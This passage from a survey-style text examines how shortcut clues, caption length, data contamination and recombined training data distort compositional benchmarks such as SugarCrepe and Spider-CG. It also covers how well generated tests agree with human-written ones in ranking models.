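Suppose a photo shows a girl in white facing a man in black. The model must choose between that description and a wrong one, "a girl in black facing a man in white". A model that only detects a girl, a man and two colours cannot tell the captions apart, so a correct choice should mean the model has matched each colour to the right person. Researchers call the wrong caption a hard negative. They usually make it by replacing, swapping or adding words, much as Gan and colleagues substitute and append clauses. The models tested are usually versions of CLIP, an OpenAI system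 that scores how well a caption fits an image.

### Wrong captions that sound wrong

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SUGARCREPE*, examined three earlier benchmarks, CREPE, ARO and VL-CheckList, whose wrong captions came from simple rules that did not check whether the result made sense. Some of these captions can be rejected without seeing the photo. ARO contains "The grass is eating the horse", VL-CheckList contains "Empty zebras", and some captions in CREPE are barely English, such as "Right has word another word".

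The researchers measured the problem with blind baselines, which are models or rules that do not receive the input they should need. They used Vera, a model that estimates how plausible a statement is, and a grammar checker. Each scored both captions without seeing the image and picked the higher-scoring one. On 9 of the 10 tasks in these benchmarks, the blind models did better than all 17 versions of CLIP. *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026) reports that GPT-2, a language model from 2019, picks the right caption 97–98% of the time on the ARO tasks that test word order.

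### How SugarCrepe balances the clues

Hsieh and colleagues built a replacement, SugarCrepe, from COCO, a collection of photos with human-written captions. They worked in three stages.

ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions, with instructions to keep them fluent and sensible. To replace an object, it listed the nouns in the caption, proposed a replacement for one and rewrote the sentence. For a swap, it first had to check whether any sensible swap existed. An old rule had turned "A woman standing behind a fence looking at an elephant" into a fence standing behind a woman. ChatGPT's version has an elephant behind the fence, looking at the woman. The researchers left out captions with an added "no" or "not", because those words alone would reveal which caption was wrong.

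They then compared the new captions with the images and removed any that were still true. If a caption mentions a man and a child on a sofa, changing "child" to "girl" may leave it true.

The last stage, adversarial refinement, removes items until the blind models can no longer tell the captions apart. For each item, the algorithm calculates two gaps:

plausibility gap = Vera(true caption) − Vera(wrong caption)

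grammar gap = Grammar(true caption) − Grammar(wrong caption)

A positive gap means the blind model would pick the true caption. Both gaps lie between −1 and 1, so each item is a point in a square. The algorithm divides the square into 100 × 100 cells and pairs each cell with the one opposite it through the centre. If one cell of a pair holds more items than the other, the algorithm keeps a random sample of them so that both cells hold the same number.

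Here is an invented example with two pairs of cells.

| Plausibility gap | Grammar gap | Items before | Items after |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.31 | +0.11 | 40 | 10 |
| −0.31 | −0.11 | 10 | 10 |
| +0.31 | −0.11 | 25 | 15 |
| −0.31 | +0.11 | 15 | 15 |

Before refinement, Vera picks the true caption in 40 + 25 = 65 of 90 items, and the grammar checker does so in 40 + 15 = 55. After refinement, each is right on 25 of 50. Combining the two gaps doesn't help either. A rule that picks the true caption in one cell picks the wrong one in the opposite cell, where both gaps have the opposite sign, and the two cells now hold equal numbers of items.

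The example loses 40 of its 90 items. With the old rule-made captions, almost all the gaps were positive, so refinement would have left very few items. The researchers therefore needed fluent captions before they could balance them.

The finished benchmark has 7,512 items. Vera scores just over 49% on each of its seven tasks and the grammar checker scores 50%, while people score between 97% and 100%. The 17 versions of CLIP do well when the wrong caption replaces an object, with a best score of 97%, but none scores above 68% when the wrong caption swaps two objects. Hsieh and colleagues warned that they had balanced only two clues, both easy for people to name, and that others might remain.

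### Length and other clues that survived

Others did remain. Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, audited 17 benchmarks of this kind, including SugarCrepe. One of their blind baselines was LLaMA2-13B, a language model from Meta. A language model gives each token of a text a probability based on the tokens before it. For a caption C with the tokens c₁ to cₙ, the audit uses two scores:

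log P(C) = Σ log P(cᵢ | c₁, …, cᵢ₋₁)

L_unnorm(C) = log P(C)

L_norm(C) = log P(C) / n

The rule is to pick the caption with the higher score. The normalised likelihood is the average log-probability per token, so it reflects how natural the wording is. The unnormalised likelihood is the sum, so it also depends on length. Log-probabilities are never above zero, so each extra token usually lowers the total. If the true caption has 8 tokens averaging −2.0 and the wrong one has 12 averaging −1.8, the totals are −16 and −21.6. The unnormalised score then favours the true caption, while the normalised score favours the wrong one.

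Udandarao and colleagues also trained small captioning models on about a billion images with text, fine-tuned them on COCO and then tested them on the captions alone. The table compares the best of these with LLaMA and with an early, fairly small version of CLIP, which also saw the images. All scores are for SugarCrepe, where guessing gives 50%.

| How the wrong caption differs | CLIP, with image | LLaMA, normalised | LLaMA, unnormalised | Captioning model, no image |
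|---|---|---|---|---|
| Added attribute | 68.2% | 51.6% | 93.6% | 99.3% |
| Added object | 77.2% | 16.3% | 92.0% | 97.8% |
| Replaced attribute | 80.0% | 55.3% | 59.0% | 74.0% |
| Replaced relation | 69.2% | 63.6% | 67.4% | 81.6% |
| Replaced object | 90.9% | 43.2% | 46.3% | 71.6% |
| Swapped attributes | 64.0% | 71.5% | 69.5% | 78.4% |
| Swapped objects | 61.4% | 65.9% | 68.7% | 74.4% |
| Average | 72.9% | 52.5% | 70.9% | 82.4% |

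The unnormalised score does best on the two tasks that add text, because adding an attribute or object makes the wrong caption longer. A rule that always picked the shorter caption would probably do about as well. Replacing a word barely changes the length, and on tasks that do this the two LLaMA scores are close.

A score far below 50% also reveals a clue. On added objects, the normalised likelihood is right only 16.3% of the time, so a rule that picked the less likely caption would score 83.7%. The average of 52.5% hides this because it is close to chance. *Whispers from the Neighbors* treats SugarCrepe as an exception among such benchmarks because GPT-2 scores only 44.4% on it. Weighted by the number of items in each task, LLaMA's normalised scores average 44.9%, close to GPT-2's. More than a quarter of the items have an added object, so GPT-2's low average may hide the same clue.

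Fine-tuning on COCO captions raised the captioning model's average score from 79.0% to 82.4%. The gain was largest on replaced objects, where the score rose from 58.5% to 71.6%. People who caption COCO photos have habits that ChatGPT's rewrites do not fully reproduce, and a model that has learned those habits can recognise the human sentence.

Larger versions of CLIP do better than the one in the audit. The best of the 17 that Hsieh and colleagues tested averages 81.9% over the seven tasks, still slightly below the blind captioning model. The audit's best blind baseline beat CLIP by 7.6 points on VL-CheckList, but by only 1.4 on VALSE, another caption benchmark.

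The refinement missed these clues because it balanced only what Vera and the grammar checker measure, and neither measures length. Udandarao and colleagues tested the grammar checker again, along with other text-only models that the refinement had not used.

| Text-only model | Added object | Replaced relation | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar checker from the refinement | 46.2% | 53.1% | 52.7% |
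| Same family, trained on a paraphrase dataset | 88.5% | 63.6% | 67.8% |
| Same family, trained on pairs of similar questions | 96.6% | 63.1% | 68.5% |
| Flan-T5-XL, a Google language model | 97.2% | 74.0% | 79.5% |

Even close relatives of the grammar checker could still tell many of the captions apart.

### Making the options alike

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, for example by using only human-written captions or generating all of them in the same way. Pearson, Wray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalisation in VLMs and Diffusion Models*, come close to this with computer-generated images of coloured shapes. Their labels, such as "yellow cube", come from a fixed list, and each is right for some images and wrong for others. They chose simple images partly because SugarCrepe's true captions are still statistically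 more likely than its false ones.

The audit also recommends matching several images with several captions at once. Winoground, a set of 400 hand-picked items, pairs two images with two captions that contain the same words in a different order. A blind model cannot see the image, so it picks the same caption both times and never gets both images right. This is the strongest protection in the audit, but it requires a suitable second image for every item.

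Another recommendation is to offer more than one right or wrong caption, since a model can pass a test with one of each half the time by guessing. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) explains that in SugarCrepe++ a model must rank two correct captions above the wrong one, which a random ranking does a third of the time.

Extra wrong captions can add a clue of their own, though. In one item from Pearson and colleagues, the image contains a yellow cube and a cyan cone. The right label is "yellow cube", and the wrong ones include "yellow cone", "cyan cube" and two unrelated shapes, such as a grey cylinder and a brown sphere. "Yellow cube" is the only label that shares a word with two others, so someone can pick it without seeing the image. CLIP cannot use this clue because it scores each label separately, but a language model that reads the whole list could.

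Finally, the audit advises against relying on one model to filter the captions. *Where Does Composition Break?* (2026) goes further than SugarCrepe by keeping only wrong captions with a likelihood close to the true caption's, and then balancing the set with three text-only models. The audit's objection still applies, because a fourth model may find a clue that these three miss. A researcher can check for such clues by scoring the finished test with a text-only model that wasn't used for filtering.

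### When the model writes its answer

In Spider-CG the model writes a query, so there are no wrong options to rule out. A clumsy question may be easy to recognise as generated, but that doesn't reveal the correct query.

The recombination rules still leave fixed patterns. Each question keeps the SELECT clause of its source, only WHERE and ORDER BY parts move, and an appended clause always comes last, after "and" or "or".

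Questions that people write are less regular than generated ones. "And" can join two columns, as in "names and ages", or two requirements that no single row can meet, as in the question about race tracks. A model that had learned Spider-CG's patterns could treat the last "and" as a signal to add a condition or a sort, without working out what it joins. On questions about the training databases, it could also copy the SELECT clause from a training question with the same opening words.

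These patterns probably had little effect on the scores that Gan and colleagues published, because none of their models trained on Spider-CG. The risk is greater for models that train on generated examples.

Recombination also gives some of the same protection as Winoground. In the example about writers, the program joins the same two conditions once with "and" and once with "or". A model that ignores the connecting word gets at most one of the two right. The program attaches sorts only with "and", so they have no such counterpart.

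A question's wording can reveal the answer even when the model has to write the answer itself. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) tests reasoning about images and video with written answers. One question asks what created the muddy channel that rescue workers are clearing, which already suggests a flash flood or mudflow. With the image removed, the model still gave that answer and invented matching visual evidence. The wording of the Spider-CG question about employees named Mark Young also suggests its answer.

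### Blind baselines for written answers

A blind baseline for a written answer hides part of the input and measures how often the model is still right. Patel, Bhattamishra and Goyal (2021) did this for arithmetic in *Are NLP Models really able to Solve Simple Math Word Problems?* In one of their problems, Jack had 8 pens, Mary had 5, and Jack gave 3 to Mary. The question is how many pens Jack has now, and the model has to write 8 − 3. They trained models on complete problems and tested them on the story alone, without the question.

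Patel and colleagues also built a model that ignores word order, and calculated the score for always writing the most common type of equation. MAWPS and ASDiv-A are existing sets of school maths problems. SVAMP is a set of 1,000 problems that they made by varying 100 from ASDiv-A, for instance by asking a different question about the same story.

| What the model receives | MAWPS | ASDiv-A | SVAMP |
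|---|---|---|---|
| The whole problem | 88.7% | 82.2% | 43.8% |
| The story without the question | 77.7% | 64.4% | 30.8% |
| The words without their order | 77.9% | 51.2% | 18.3% |
| Nothing (most common equation) | 17.7% | 21.2% | 11.7% |

The model without word order often relied on a single word. It correctly solved a problem about delivering 3 letters "at every house" to 8 houses by multiplying 3 by 8. When the researchers changed the problem to state the total of 24 letters and ask for the number of houses, the model still multiplied and answered 72 instead of 8.

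Scores without the question are less than half as high on SVAMP as on ASDiv-A, but scores on whole problems are also lower. The score without the question is 78% of the full score on ASDiv-A and 70% on SVAMP, so SVAMP's variations removed less of the guesswork than the drop in scores without the question would suggest.

Several blind baselines would suit Spider-CG:

- **Hide the moved clause.** The model receives the main clause and the list of tables and columns. If it often produces the right query, the conditions are predictable. A guess only needs the right column and comparison to pass exact match, so execution match should accompany it.
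- **Hide the main clause.** This shows how often the model can guess SELECT from the condition.
- **Remove "and" or "or".** If the score barely changes, the model was not using the word.
- **Hide the tables and columns.** *LuthorSQL* (2026) describes a probe that gives a model only the question and the database's name, and runs the query it writes. A model that names the right columns without having seen them has probably memorised the database. This makes sense for general language models, but not for one that trained on the same databases.
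- **Reuse old queries.** Finegan-Dollak and colleagues calculated what their template-filling system would score if it always chose and filled the best template. With an ordinary split, the result was 100% for the questions about university courses and 69% for a set about flights. For Spider-CG, this figure would show how many questions need no new query template at all.

All of these checks test what a model can already guess. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a stricter check in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, which measures what a text-only model could learn from the test itself. They divide the test questions into five parts, train the model on four of them with the answers, score it on the fifth, and repeat until every part has been used for scoring. The method is meant for a test's designers to use before release.

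They tried it on VSI-Bench, a set of template-generated questions about videos of rooms. On the questions with numerical answers, the blind model's score rose from 24.0 to 46.0 after this training. More than half of the counting questions have the answer 2, which a model can learn only from the other questions. An ordinary blind test would have missed this pattern. On multiple-choice questions, the untrained blind model scored 25.5 on VSI-Bench and 24.2 on MMStar, a benchmark of questions selected to require images. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench and only 5.4 on MMStar.

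The same clause occurs in many of Spider-CG's generated questions, so a random split would put copies of it in both the training and test sets and inflate the blind model's score. Keeping each database in one set would prevent this. When Brown and colleagues kept all questions about the same scene together, the score of a simpler blind model fell from 43.0 to 38.8.

Removing predictable questions helps, but it also changes the mix of questions in the test. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. For a model fine-tuned on similar questions, this widened the gap between its scores with and without video from 12.4 to 16.7 points. Removing the same number of questions at random left the gap at 12.4. But the filters removed 85.7% of one type of question about directions and only 2.3% of an easier type. In a recombined test, filters like these could remove whole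 types of combination.

### Interpreting a blind score

Blind models sometimes succeed by luck, so the baseline needs repeated runs. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra three times on each of 522 tasks without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once, but only 4 all three times. Three random guesses on a two-way question have a 7 in 8 chance of including at least one correct answer, so if all 67 tasks were passed this way, the model would have guessed on about 77. It would then have passed about 10 of those all three times by chance, more than the 4 observed.

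*Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out that a high blind score shows that a clue exists, but not that other models use it. CLIP scored 90.9% on replaced objects, well above the blind captioning model's score, so CLIP must be getting something from the image. A researcher can test whether a model relies on a clue by changing only the clue and checking whether the model's answer changes.

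A low blind score doesn't rule out clues either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) demonstrates this with a dataset in which a model has to decide how one sentence relates to another. Each sentence contains a code word, and the two words together reveal the answer, though neither does alone. A model that sees both sentences can therefore get every answer right without understanding them, but the code words don't help a model that sees only one sentence do better than chance. In Spider-CG, a question's opening words and the list of columns might together make a query predictable even if neither does alone, and a baseline that hid one of them would not detect this.

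## Keeping the test separate from training

The patterns in a generated test matter most if the model has already learned them. A model can learn them most directly by training on output from the same program, which is tempting because recombination is also an easy way to produce training data.

### Recombined examples as training data

Six years before Spider-CG, Jia and Liang (2016) recombined examples to train a parser in *Data Recombination for Neural Semantic Parsing*. Their program turned training questions into templates with slots. From the GeoQuery questions "what states border texas?" and "what is the highest mountain in ohio?" it could make "what states border ohio?", with the same change in the query. It could also put a whole phrase into a slot, as in "what is the highest mountain in states border texas?" The English is clumsy, but the query is correct. The program could also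 join two unrelated questions, and the parser then had to write both queries.

Recombined examples made up half of each pass through the training data. The table gives the parser's accuracy on GeoQuery and on ATIS, a set of questions about flights.

| Added training examples | GeoQuery | ATIS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 76.3% |
| Names swapped | 85.4% | 79.9% |
| Phrases swapped | 87.5% | not used |
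| Two questions concatenated | 84.6% | 79.0% |
| Best mixture of methods | 89.3% | 83.3% |

Concatenating questions adds no information about how the parts of one question fit together, yet the best mixture on each dataset included it. Jia and Liang attribute this to length, since a longer input forces the network to learn which words matter for each part of the output. In an experiment on artificial data, training on longer examples helped more than training on short ones, even though the test examples were all short. Entirely new examples helped more than recombined ones.

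These gains are convincing because the test questions did not come from the recombination program. On GeoQuery, the extra 4.3 points come from 12 more correct answers on the standard 280 test questions.

Gan and colleagues suggest that Spider-CG could also serve as extra training data. A researcher who trains on it needs a different test. Training on the subsets from Spider's training databases and testing on the subsets from its development databases would keep the databases separate, but the same program would have joined the clauses in both.

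A parser trained on thousands of appended questions, such as the request for writers with more than one book and a book that costs more than 40, can learn to write the NatSQL for the first part and then add a condition or a sort for whatever follows "and", because the program never appends anything else. This approach fails on "List the writers who have written more than one book and the titles of those books", where the words after "and" add a column to SELECT. The parser's score on generated questions could rise a lot without any improvement on questions that people write.

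Dividing the generated questions at random is worse. Spider-CG also contains the request about writers with its conditions reversed. If 80% of the questions go into training, the reversed version of a test question like this one will be in the training set four times out of five.

### Wrong captions in training and in the test

Hsieh and colleagues measured this kind of familiarity on image captions. Other researchers had trained CLIP to reject generated wrong captions, which produced large gains on existing tests. Hsieh and colleagues repeated this training on COCO and scored the resulting models on two tests with the same true captions. For the older style of test, they generated wrong captions with CREPE's code, which also produced the wrong captions for training. The other test, SugarCrepe, used wrong captions from ChatGPT.

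The table shows accuracy after fine-tuning one version of CLIP in four ways. "Negated" captions contain an added "no" or "not". SugarCrepe leaves out such captions, so its closest task is the one with added objects or attributes.

| Fine-tuning data | Old test: replaced | Old test: swapped | Old test: negated | SugarCrepe: replaced | SugarCrepe: swapped | SugarCrepe: added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
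| True captions only | 77.1% | 68.8% | 61.2% | 84.8% | 70.8% | 85.6% |
| Also replaced words | 94.5% | 90.0% | 85.1% | 88.3% | 74.9% | 90.2% |
| Also swapped words | 82.9% | 94.5% | 77.6% | 85.5% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Also negated captions | 77.2% | 68.9% | 99.5% | 85.0% | 70.3% | 85.8% |

Training on swapped words added 25.7 points on the old swap test and 5.4 on SugarCrepe's. Training on replaced words added 17.5 points on the old replacement test and 3.5 on SugarCrepe's. The model trained on negated captions reached 99.5% on the old negation test, about the same as people, but gained almost nothing on any other task. It had probably learned that a caption with "no" or "not" is wrong.

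Training on replaced words also raised the old swap score by 21 points, although the model had not trained on swaps. It may have learned to recognise the awkward wording that CREPE's rules produce, whichever rule is used. SugarCrepe has clues of its own, so even the small gains there may not come entirely from understanding the images better.

Fine-tuning on true captions alone raised the SugarCrepe score on added words from 75.1% to 85.6%, a larger gain than any set of wrong captions produced when added afterwards. Some of this gain may come from learning the habits of COCO's captioners, who also wrote SugarCrepe's true captions. According to *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval* (2026), ARO, VALSE and VL-CheckList also include images from COCO or Visual Genome, another public collection, and four of the best models on such tests had all been fine-tuned on COCO.

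Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, checked whether the tested combinations occur in COCO. In the part of ARO that swaps attributes, 79.8% of the true captions overlap with object-attribute pairings found in COCO, compared with 41.8% of the wrong ones. A model could therefore do well by choosing the more familiar pairing. Only 1.2% of the items have no overlap. When Peng and colleagues removed this clue by keeping only items where all or none of the pairings occur in COCO, the ranking of the models changed.

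Another check is to reword the true caption without changing its meaning. Kamath, Hsieh and colleagues did this for older tests in *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality*. If the true caption is "brown grass" and the wrong one is "blue grass", a model should also prefer "chestnut grass" to "blue grass". On captions with a replaced word, ordinary CLIP ranked the original caption above the wrong one 61.6% of the time, and ranked both correct captions above it 46.8% of the time. For DAC-LLM, a version of CLIP trained partly on generated wrong captions, the figures were 87.6% and 48.9%, so its lead over ordinary CLIP fell from 26 points to 2 when the reworded caption was included.

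Part of each drop is expected because the stricter test lowers the accuracy of random guessing from 50% to 33.3%. But DAC-LLM accepted one correct caption and rejected the other on 40.1% of items, compared with 23.2% for CLIP. It seems to have learned to treat changed captions as wrong. Adding correct rewordings to the training data reduced the problem, though training on one kind of rewording did not carry over to the other.

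### When the tested system uses the generator's tools

A system can share a tool with the generator without training on any generated question. For example, Gan and colleagues' clause-by-clause models cut the test questions with the same program that cut Spider's questions. The program's cuts agree with the original ones at least 90.4% of the time on every subset when a difference of two tokens is allowed, but agreement falls to 86.0% for appended questions about the training databases when only one is allowed.

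This doesn't reveal any gold answers, because the program supplies only the position of each clause and the model still has to write the NatSQL. It also doesn't affect the models that read whole questions, so the evidence that those models struggle with appended questions is still valid.

It weakens the case that writing one clause at a time would help as much on questions written by people. The table shows how many points the method added to each model that already wrote NatSQL.

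| Model | Spider development questions | Appended, training databases | Appended, new databases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with GAP | +0.6 | +14.7 | +7.8 |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | −0.2 | +25.2 | +8.4 |
| RAT-SQL with GloVe | +1.5 | +31.5 | +9.6 |
| GNN | −5.1 | +21.7 | +9.5 |

The method made little difference or did harm on questions that people wrote. That comparison isn't decisive, because Spider's questions are shorter and leave less to combine. The program cuts ordinary questions well, but it is uncertain how well it cuts long questions from people. If it cut an extra 10 in every 100 of those badly and the model failed all the badly cut ones, accuracy would fall by about 7 points, nearly the whole gain. This estimate uses the accuracy that RAT-SQL with GAP reached on appended questions about new databases. Gan and colleagues expect imperfect cuts to matter less than this.

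A researcher could test whether the shared program is responsible for the gain by having people split a few hundred appended questions into clauses, or by using a splitter built on a different parser. If the clause-by-clause scores hardly changed, the program would not be responsible.

### Words the model has met before

COGS tests whether a network that has seen "hedgehog" only as a subject in training can use it as an object. This works for a network trained from scratch. But T5 was pretrained on about a trillion tokens of web text, which almost certainly included "hedgehog" in every grammatical role, so the COGS training set no longer controls which uses of the word the model has seen.

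Psychologists avoid this problem by testing children with invented words. A child who says "two wugs" cannot be remembering the plural and must have applied a rule. Researchers tried the same approach on T5, replacing the 21 controlled words in COGS with strings such as "bahufowu" after checking that these did not occur in T5's training text. In a separate experiment, they used new tokens added to the model's vocabulary after pre-training. T5 scored 83.3% on the generalisation set with real words, 64–69% with invented strings and 32.3% with new tokens. Two other ways of setting the new tokens' starting values gave about 6%.

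An unfamiliar word could be hard to process even in a familiar position, so the researchers also tested new sentences in which each word kept its role from training. The table compares these with sentences that put the words in new roles.

| Controlled words | Familiar role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 97.3% | 96.3% |
| Invented strings | 70–78% | 74–80% |
| New tokens | 79.3% | 36.8% |

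With invented strings, T5 scored about the same in familiar and new roles, so its loss of roughly 20 points comes from handling strange words and does not show a specific weakness in combining them. With new tokens, it scored more than 40 points lower in new roles than in familiar ones, which looks like a failure to generalise.

But the new tokens may be an unfairly hard test. A smaller T5 scored 27.9% with them after full pre-training and 74.9% with no pre-training. Pre-training seems to make it harder for a network to use tokens added later, so the drop from 83.3% to 32.3% is a poor measure of how much earlier exposure inflated the original score. The lower score on invented strings is the better guide to how T5 would handle an unknown word in practice.

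The problem extends to clauses. A test designer can make "with more than 4 cylinders" follow only one main clause in the training set, but similar phrases probably followed many others in the language model's pretraining data. Sun and colleagues found that compositional tests with carefully controlled vocabulary produced more similar rankings of models.

### When the source questions are public

Recombining Spider's questions does not make them new to a model that has memorised them. If the model has memorised only the original questions, its score on them will probably be too high, and the drop in its score on Spider-CG will exaggerate its difficulty with new combinations. If it was also trained on Spider-CG, which Gan and colleagues put online with its gold answers, the drop will probably look too small.

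Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models in Text-to-SQL*, tested GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on Spider and on 202 new questions called Termite. They wrote Termite's ten databases by hand and encrypted the files to keep them out of search engines. Ten people who knew SQL chose the right query from three options 94% of the time on Termite and 91% on Spider, so the new questions were probably no harder. GPT-3.5 did significantly worse on Termite than on Spider. The researchers also hid a quarter of the column names in each database and asked the model to restore them, since a model that has seen the files should restore more of them.

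*SPENCE* provides newer evidence from reworded questions. It used GPT-5 to write ten versions of each question in four public datasets, then ranked the versions by how far their grammatical structure was from the original. It tested six language models and calculated Kendall's τ, which is −1 when accuracy falls at every step away from the original and 0 when there is no trend.

| Dataset | Released | Average τ |
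|---|---|---|
| Spider | September 2018 | −0.89 |
| SParC | June 2019 | −0.76 |
| CoSQL | October 2019 | −0.71 |
| BIRD | May 2023 | −0.35 |

The decline is steadiest on the oldest dataset, as one would expect if models had seen more copies of it. Length did not explain the pattern, which also held among rewordings that shared a similar number of words with the original. It held on Spider too when LLaMA-4 Maverick wrote the rewordings instead of GPT-5, although the three models tested lost less, 6 to 8 points on the most distant versions.

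The evidence is still indirect, because the datasets differ in style as well as age. One published failure may not be due to memorisation. The original Spider question asks for "distinct countries", and the query needs the SQL keyword DISTINCT. When the question was reworded to ask for "unique countries", the model left out DISTINCT, possibly because the wording no longer hinted at the keyword.

### A separation checklist

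For a new recombined test, these steps deal with most of the problems:

1. Divide the source questions before recombining them. To test new databases, keep each database on one side. To test new combinations of familiar clauses, hold out every pairing in both orders and in all its wordings. A program can find these by sorting the conditions in each NatSQL query and comparing the results.
2. List all the data the tested model trained on, including any generated examples. If a recombination program supplied some of them, add test questions written by people or by a program with different rules.
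3. List the tools that the generator and the tested system share, such as a splitter, a converter or a language model. Replace each one in turn and score the system again.
4. Where the training data are searchable, sort the test items by what occurs there. *CREPE* (2023) did this for three public collections of images and captions, with familiar combinations, new combinations and new parts in separate groups. In a multiple-choice test, the wrong options should be as familiar as the right ones.
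5. For a pre-trained model, make a second version of the test with invented names for tables, columns and values, changed consistently in the question, database and query. Include familiar combinations with the same invented names, to measure how much the names alone lower the score.
6. Check for memorised data before interpreting the score. Besides masked column names, *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) lists asking a model to complete benchmark items and comparing the probability it gives to a dataset in its published order with that of shuffled versions. A model that never saw the file has no reason to prefer the published order. This last check needs access to the model's probabilities.
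7. Keep some source databases private and write new ones from time to time. Withholding only the generated questions is not enough. Gan and colleagues' program goes through every pair of elements, so anyone with the program and the labelled clauses can produce the whole test again.

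## Do generated and human-written tests agree?

A score on Spider-CG is most useful if it predicts how a model would handle questions that people write. Gan and colleagues believe it does, at least for substituted questions. Their models scored about the same on Spider's development questions as on the substituted questions about the same databases. They conclude that the generated sentences are much like natural ones for a model, and the results should carry over to real use.

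### Similar scores on substituted questions

Scores on the substituted and human-written questions are close, differing by at most 3.1 points across the ten system versions tested. Five versions scored higher on the substituted questions, four scored lower and one scored the same on both.

The substituted set has more easy queries (37.6% against 24.1%), so a model should score higher on it. If it scores the same, something else is probably offsetting this advantage, such as awkward wording or faulty gold queries. Even with equal scores, the model could be failing on different things, such as joins in one set and sorting in the other.

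Gan and colleagues "further speculate" that the appended questions are also close to natural language, because a similar program made them. The scores don't support this, since every version scored between 6 and 29 points lower on the appended questions than on Spider's. If equal scores are evidence of resemblance, this drop is evidence against it, unless the drop comes from harder queries, in which case the scores can't be used to judge the wording. The similar program is weak support too, because appending can cause problems that substitution does not, such as adding a sort to a request for a single item. The manual check of 2,000 questions doesn't settle the matter, because the judge decided whether the questions made sense, not whether anyone would write them.

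A direct test would give people the gold queries of several hundred appended questions and ask them to write their own question for each. The query would then be identical in both versions and only the wording would differ. With 400 pairs, if a model got exactly one version right in 20% of them, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.20 / 400) ≈ 0.022

so the test could detect a gap of about 5 points.

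### Agreement about which model is better

Two tests can produce very different scores and still put models in the same order, which is enough for choosing between them. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Do Question Answering Modeling Improvements Hold Across Benchmarks?*, call this agreement concurrence. They define it as the correlation between the scores that a set of modelling approaches gets on one test and on another. Sun and colleagues measure it with Kendall's τ, which compares the models two at a time:

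τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Four of the systems that Gan and colleagues tested make a small example.

| System | Spider development | Appended, new databases |
|---|---|---|
| RAT-SQL with GAP, writing SQL | 72.7% | 44.2% |
| RAT-SQL with BERT, writing SQL | 72.0% | 47.2% |
| RAT-SQL with GloVe, writing NatSQL | 63.2% | 34.5% |
| GNN, writing NatSQL | 54.4% | 25.1% |

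Four systems form six pairs. Both tests put five of the pairs in the same order and disagree only about GAP and BERT, so

τ = (5 − 1) / 6 ≈ 0.67

Every system lost more than 24 points, yet the order barely changed.

The same calculation for all ten versions, which form 45 pairs, gives a τ of 0.78 between Spider's development questions and the substituted ones. Five pairs change order, all among four versions of RAT-SQL that scored within 0.8 points of one another on Spider, so chance could explain every change. The agreement in ranking supports Gan and colleagues' argument better than the similar totals do.

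For the appended questions τ is 0.64, and the disagreement is less random. Eight pairs of models change order, and in six of them a model that writes one clause at a time overtakes one that doesn't. A researcher's decision about whether to use that method would therefore depend on which test they used.

### Concurrence among compositional tests

Sun and colleagues measured concurrence among tests intended to assess compositional generalisation. They used 18 splits of four datasets, two generated (SCAN and COGS) and two written by people (GeoQuery and Spider). The six modelling approaches were two LSTMs, a transformer trained from scratch, the pre-trained models T5 and BART, and Neural-BTG, a system designed for compositional tasks. They trained each approach separately on every split, so the study compares methods rather than finished models.

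| Splits compared | Average τ |
|---|---|
| A split with itself, using different random seeds | 0.76 |
| Two splits of human-written data | 0.54 |
| Two splits of generated data | 0.22 |
| One of each | 0.19 |
| All pairs of different splits | 0.22 |

A random seed determines a network's starting values and the order of its training examples. The value of 0.76 means that changing the seed alone can reorder the approaches, and it is a practical upper limit for the other comparisons. Liu, Lee and colleagues had treated a τ above 0.8 as high. Sun and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.7, and only 10 of the 153 pairs of splits exceeded it.

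Some of those ten may have done so by chance. Six approaches can be ranked in 720 orders, and 20 of these have a τ of at least 0.7 with any given order. If all the rankings were unrelated, about 4 of the 153 pairs would reach 0.7. This is a rough estimate, because Sun and colleagues trained each approach several times.

The choice of dataset affected concurrence slightly more than the way it was split. Different splits of the same dataset had an average concurrence of 0.38, and the same kind of split on different datasets had 0.32. Length splits can rank models differently even though they have the same purpose. T5 scored 35.4% on Spider's length split and the one-directional LSTM scored 12.7%, but on SCAN's length split the LSTM was slightly ahead, with 15.3% to T5's 14.1%. Concurrence between length splits averaged 0.16 across the four datasets.

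Difficulty does not explain the low figures. The correlation between two splits' average scores and their concurrence was 0.026, or practically nothing.

The results for generated data depend heavily on SCAN, which supplies eight of the ten generated splits. Nearly two thirds of the generated pairs compare one SCAN split with another. The value of 0.19 may be too pessimistic for recombined tests such as Spider-CG, because people wrote the clauses in Spider-CG but none of the wording in SCAN or COGS.

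### Generated questions made from human text

Question answering offers a closer parallel. Liu, Lee and colleagues compared 32 tests using 20 approaches from 2016 to 2020. Six tests with human-written questions mostly agreed with one another (τ between 0.69 and 0.94). The comparison also included five cloze tests, in which a program removes a word from an existing text and the model has to supply it. Like a recombined question, a cloze question is human wording altered by a program. Three of the five had a concurrence of 0.85 to 0.88 with SQuAD, a standard test whose questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages.

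Another test, bAbI, whose stories are generated by a program from a simulated world of people and objects, had low concurrence with the human-written tests. Artificial text does not fully explain this, because Liu and colleagues also built a test without natural language that had high concurrence with the human-written ones. That test required models to match related words in the question and the passage, which also helps with ordinary questions. Concurrence between two tests therefore depends on whether the same skills help models on both.

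Filtering out the examples that one model solves can also make a test unreliable for comparing weaker models. ReCoRD, one of the cloze tests, excludes every example that a strong model of the time answered correctly. Its concurrence with SQuAD was low for approaches weaker than that model and high for stronger ones.

### Questions written by a language model

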